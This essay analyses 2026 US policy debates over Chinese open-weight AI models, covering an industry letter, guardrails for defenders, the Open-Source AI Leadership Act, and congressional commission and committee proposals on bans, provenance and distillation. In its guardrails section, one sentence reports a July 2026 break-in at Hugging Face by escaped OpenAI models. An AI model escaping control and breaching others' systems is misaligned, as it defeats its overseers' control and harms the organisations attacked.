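Just Security points out that the letter does not mention China. This is a serious weakness, because the restrictions under discussion were for Chinese models. The signatories' case for customer choice applies to Qwen as much as to Nemotron, but their case for American leadership applies to Qwen only if cheap Chinese models help American companies more than they hurt American developers.

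Some of the letter's signatories benefit from Chinese models. DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere the month after it signed.

Supporters of open models also had some success with the administration. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the federal review of AI models appears to leave out open-weight ones, both Chinese and American, and attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Its argument for including open-weight models does not depend on where a model comes from, so it is easier to reconcile with the letter than a rule aimed only at China.

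### Guardrails and defenders

Kimi K3's lack of guardrails worried officials. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* accepts that open models lack the protections of closed ones, but argues that those protections can stop a security team from using a closed model to find and fix holes in other people's software. It cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models as an example.

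This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models with few restrictions, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same models. A developer could instead give approved security teams access to a closed model, though the teams would then depend on the developer's approval and might have to send it sensitive code. Defenders could also use an American open model, so the argument does not settle whether a water company should run a Chinese one.

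### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, from Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, is meant to help American open models without banning Chinese ones. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, lists it as H.R. 10152, one of twelve bills on a House agenda for 1 September 2026.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department promote American open models, identify what stops people from adopting them and work with American companies, according to Rep. Gabe Evans' office in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The department would also publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026).

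The House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade passed the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. After that, the bill would still have to pass the House and the Senate. Global Times described the subcommittee's action as an advance by "the US Congress", which overstates it.

If the department studied barriers to adoption, it might find that the most important one is a lack of good small American models. Qwen's small models are very strong, but an American competitor would be cheap to train. On the assumptions used for Ergo, the final run for a model with seven billion parameters would cost about $2 million. Luong expects factories to use small models, so supporting their development could help with the second loop as well as the first.

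Global Times said the bill showed a "deep-seated anxiety" about China's progress and a habit of turning technology into a geopolitical contest. It also pointed out that a handful of companies with closed models have long dominated the American AI industry. The second point is stronger, because a Commerce Department programme can recommend American open models but cannot make companies such as Anthropic release their best models openly.

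The charge of geopolitical motives applies to both governments, since Beijing also wants influence through open models and has drafted export rules for the best ones. A programme to promote American models would still let American companies keep using Qwen.

### The Commission's recommendations

The Commission made formal recommendations in its annual report of 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉：AI、芯片与数据安全成重点* (2026) counts 30, ten of which the Commission treats as priorities. The recommendations cover trade, medicines, Taiwan and undersea cables as well as AI.

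The Commission went further than Luong on Chinese open-weight models. It proposed requiring an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation for anyone who wants to use one in areas such as critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wants companies to disclose more about where their models come from.

Such a rule might cover a customer service assistant that reads private messages, but probably not a camera system that checks toys for scratches.

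The assessors would have to decide whether an approval of a model such as Qwen also covered its derivatives. Fine-tuning and compression can both change a model's behaviour, as the tests of Perplexity's version of R1 showed, so a single approval for every derivative would provide little evidence of how the version a power company runs would behave. But if each derivative needed its own approval, a company might have to pay for a new assessment after every update.

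The Commission proposes amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs, including capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The January 2026 rule already made exporters fill American orders first. The new test would extend to earlier stages of production, because memory chips used in processors for China are unavailable for processors for American buyers.

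Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the third quarter, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The day before the Commission's report came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said these shipments had stopped.

The Commission's main proposal on data is a "US Data Initiative", which would coordinate how the federal government manages data and recognises them as assets. This comes closest to answering Luong's complaint that the United States has no equivalent of China's effort to turn industrial data into an asset, although federal records are a poor substitute for a factory's own data.

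Radio Free Asia also describes stricter rules for data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Brokers would need a person's consent to sell their information, and even with consent could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. The rules would protect Americans' privacy but have little effect on the second loop, which depends mainly on data that Chinese companies collect in China.

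### The House committees' proposals

Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published twelve recommendations in five groups:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set lasting rules and work with allies

The first group of proposals follows from the committees' finding that the United States has no open-weight model competitive "at the price and performance the market demands". In their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees say American companies should not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. They propose an American open-weight AI initiative.

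Ergo is good enough to cast some doubt on that finding, at least for performance. But it is a large model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and many companies want a small one that does a simple job cheaply.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the other measures the committees want. They want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

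A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have required Anysphere to name Kimi K2.5 as the base model, so customers would not have had to wait for an outside developer to identify it. The list would be less useful if a supplier earlier in the supply chain had renamed a model and omitted its origin.

Contractors would need this information to obey the proposed ban. A federal contractor might never download a Chinese model, but its programmers might use Cursor. Lawmakers would have to decide whether Composer 2 still counts as Chinese after Anysphere's extra training, and whether the ban covers code that a programmer wrote with it. The ban would miss many derivatives if lawmakers defined Chinese models narrowly, but a broad definition could force contractors to investigate all the software they use.

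The chairmen support their case with the histories of Huawei and DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police forces, farmers and federal agencies had come to rely on DJI's cheap drones before the government moved to restrict new foreign-made models in December 2025. A similar rule for AI would leave existing copies of AI models in place, as the drone restrictions did with existing drones, but the copies would lose value faster than the drones because AI models improve so quickly.

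Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the committees' work, told Smalley that the work matters because it explains the risk of not competing seriously in the market for cheap open models. That argument supports the first group of proposals better than it supports the bans, because a company that can get a good American model at a similar price has much less reason to choose a Chinese one, even without a ban.

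### Penalties for distillation

The committees would penalize illicit extraction, but the case of Z.ai suggests that penalties have limited effect. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and American companies could keep downloading its models because the list does not restrict what they get from it.

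New penalties could have a wider effect if they also covered the American firms that, according to the committees, help supply data for Chinese models. Those firms have offices, customers and bank accounts under the jurisdiction of American courts.

The industry letter distinguishes ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction. A lab that distils its own model, or an open one whose licence allows it, harms nobody. A law based on how a lab got its data would be less likely to catch American researchers than one based on the technique. It would also be easier to enforce, because a court could identify fraudulent accounts or a breach of contract more easily than it could decide whether one model had learned too much from another.

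If Chan is right that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, even perfect enforcement against it would have a limited effect, because the labs would still have their own research and whatever they have already collected.

### What the proposals would change

| Aim | Main proposals | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| More American open models | Computing marketplaces in the AI Action Plan, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the House committees' open-weight initiative | First |
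| Better knowledge of what is in use | The House committees' bill of materials, the Commission's disclosure rules, Luong's measurement work | Mostly the first |
| Limits on Chinese models | The Commission's assessments and authorisations, the House committees' bans, possibly Luong's reciprocity rules | First |
| Penalties for distillation | The House committees' costs on illicit extraction | First |
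| More AI in industry | Luong's extension of the Genesis Mission and her review of training | Second |

Luong wrote in March that the American response dealt mainly with open models and computing power, and this was still true in November. The House committees and the Commission added much on security, but neither made spreading AI through American factories a main aim of its proposals on Chinese models.

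Limits on Chinese models would probably slow the first loop only slightly. Airbnb doesn't pay Alibaba or send it customer conversations, so Alibaba would lose little more than publicity if Airbnb stopped using Qwen. Developers in other countries could keep using Chinese models. The limits make more sense as a way to protect American power stations and government offices than as a way to hold back Chinese labs.

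More American open models would compete with China's in every country, which no American ban could do. They would also give companies an alternative if Beijing stopped the release of Chinese models. But American models would be open to Chinese developers too, as Llama was, so this approach would also help some Chinese labs.

### AI in American factories

Luong contrasts China's plans for industrial AI with American policy, which has mostly funded frontier development through measures such as the CHIPS Act's subsidies for chipmaking and research grants from the National Science Foundation. Others have called for a change of emphasis. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wants the United States to pursue superintelligence and also spread less powerful models widely. The industry letter likewise says that America will win by bringing AI into factories, hospitals and farms, though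 most of its requests would help model developers.

A version of the Genesis Mission for manufacturing could pay factories to try AI systems and measure the results. The government could ask each factory to compare its first model with a later one trained on data from its production line. That would help the factories and test whether the second loop works, which neither Luong nor the Commission has shown.

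The Tsinghua robot experiments suggest that such a programme should include many kinds of factory, because varied data helped the robots far more than extra recordings of the same task. The government would have to persuade competing companies to share what they record. It could make sharing a condition of funding, but companies with the most valuable data might then decline to take part.

A public programme could make better use of the robots American factories have, but the United States would still have fewer places than China to collect data. It installed about a ninth as many industrial robots as China in 2024, and closing a gap of that size would take much more investment in manufacturing itself.
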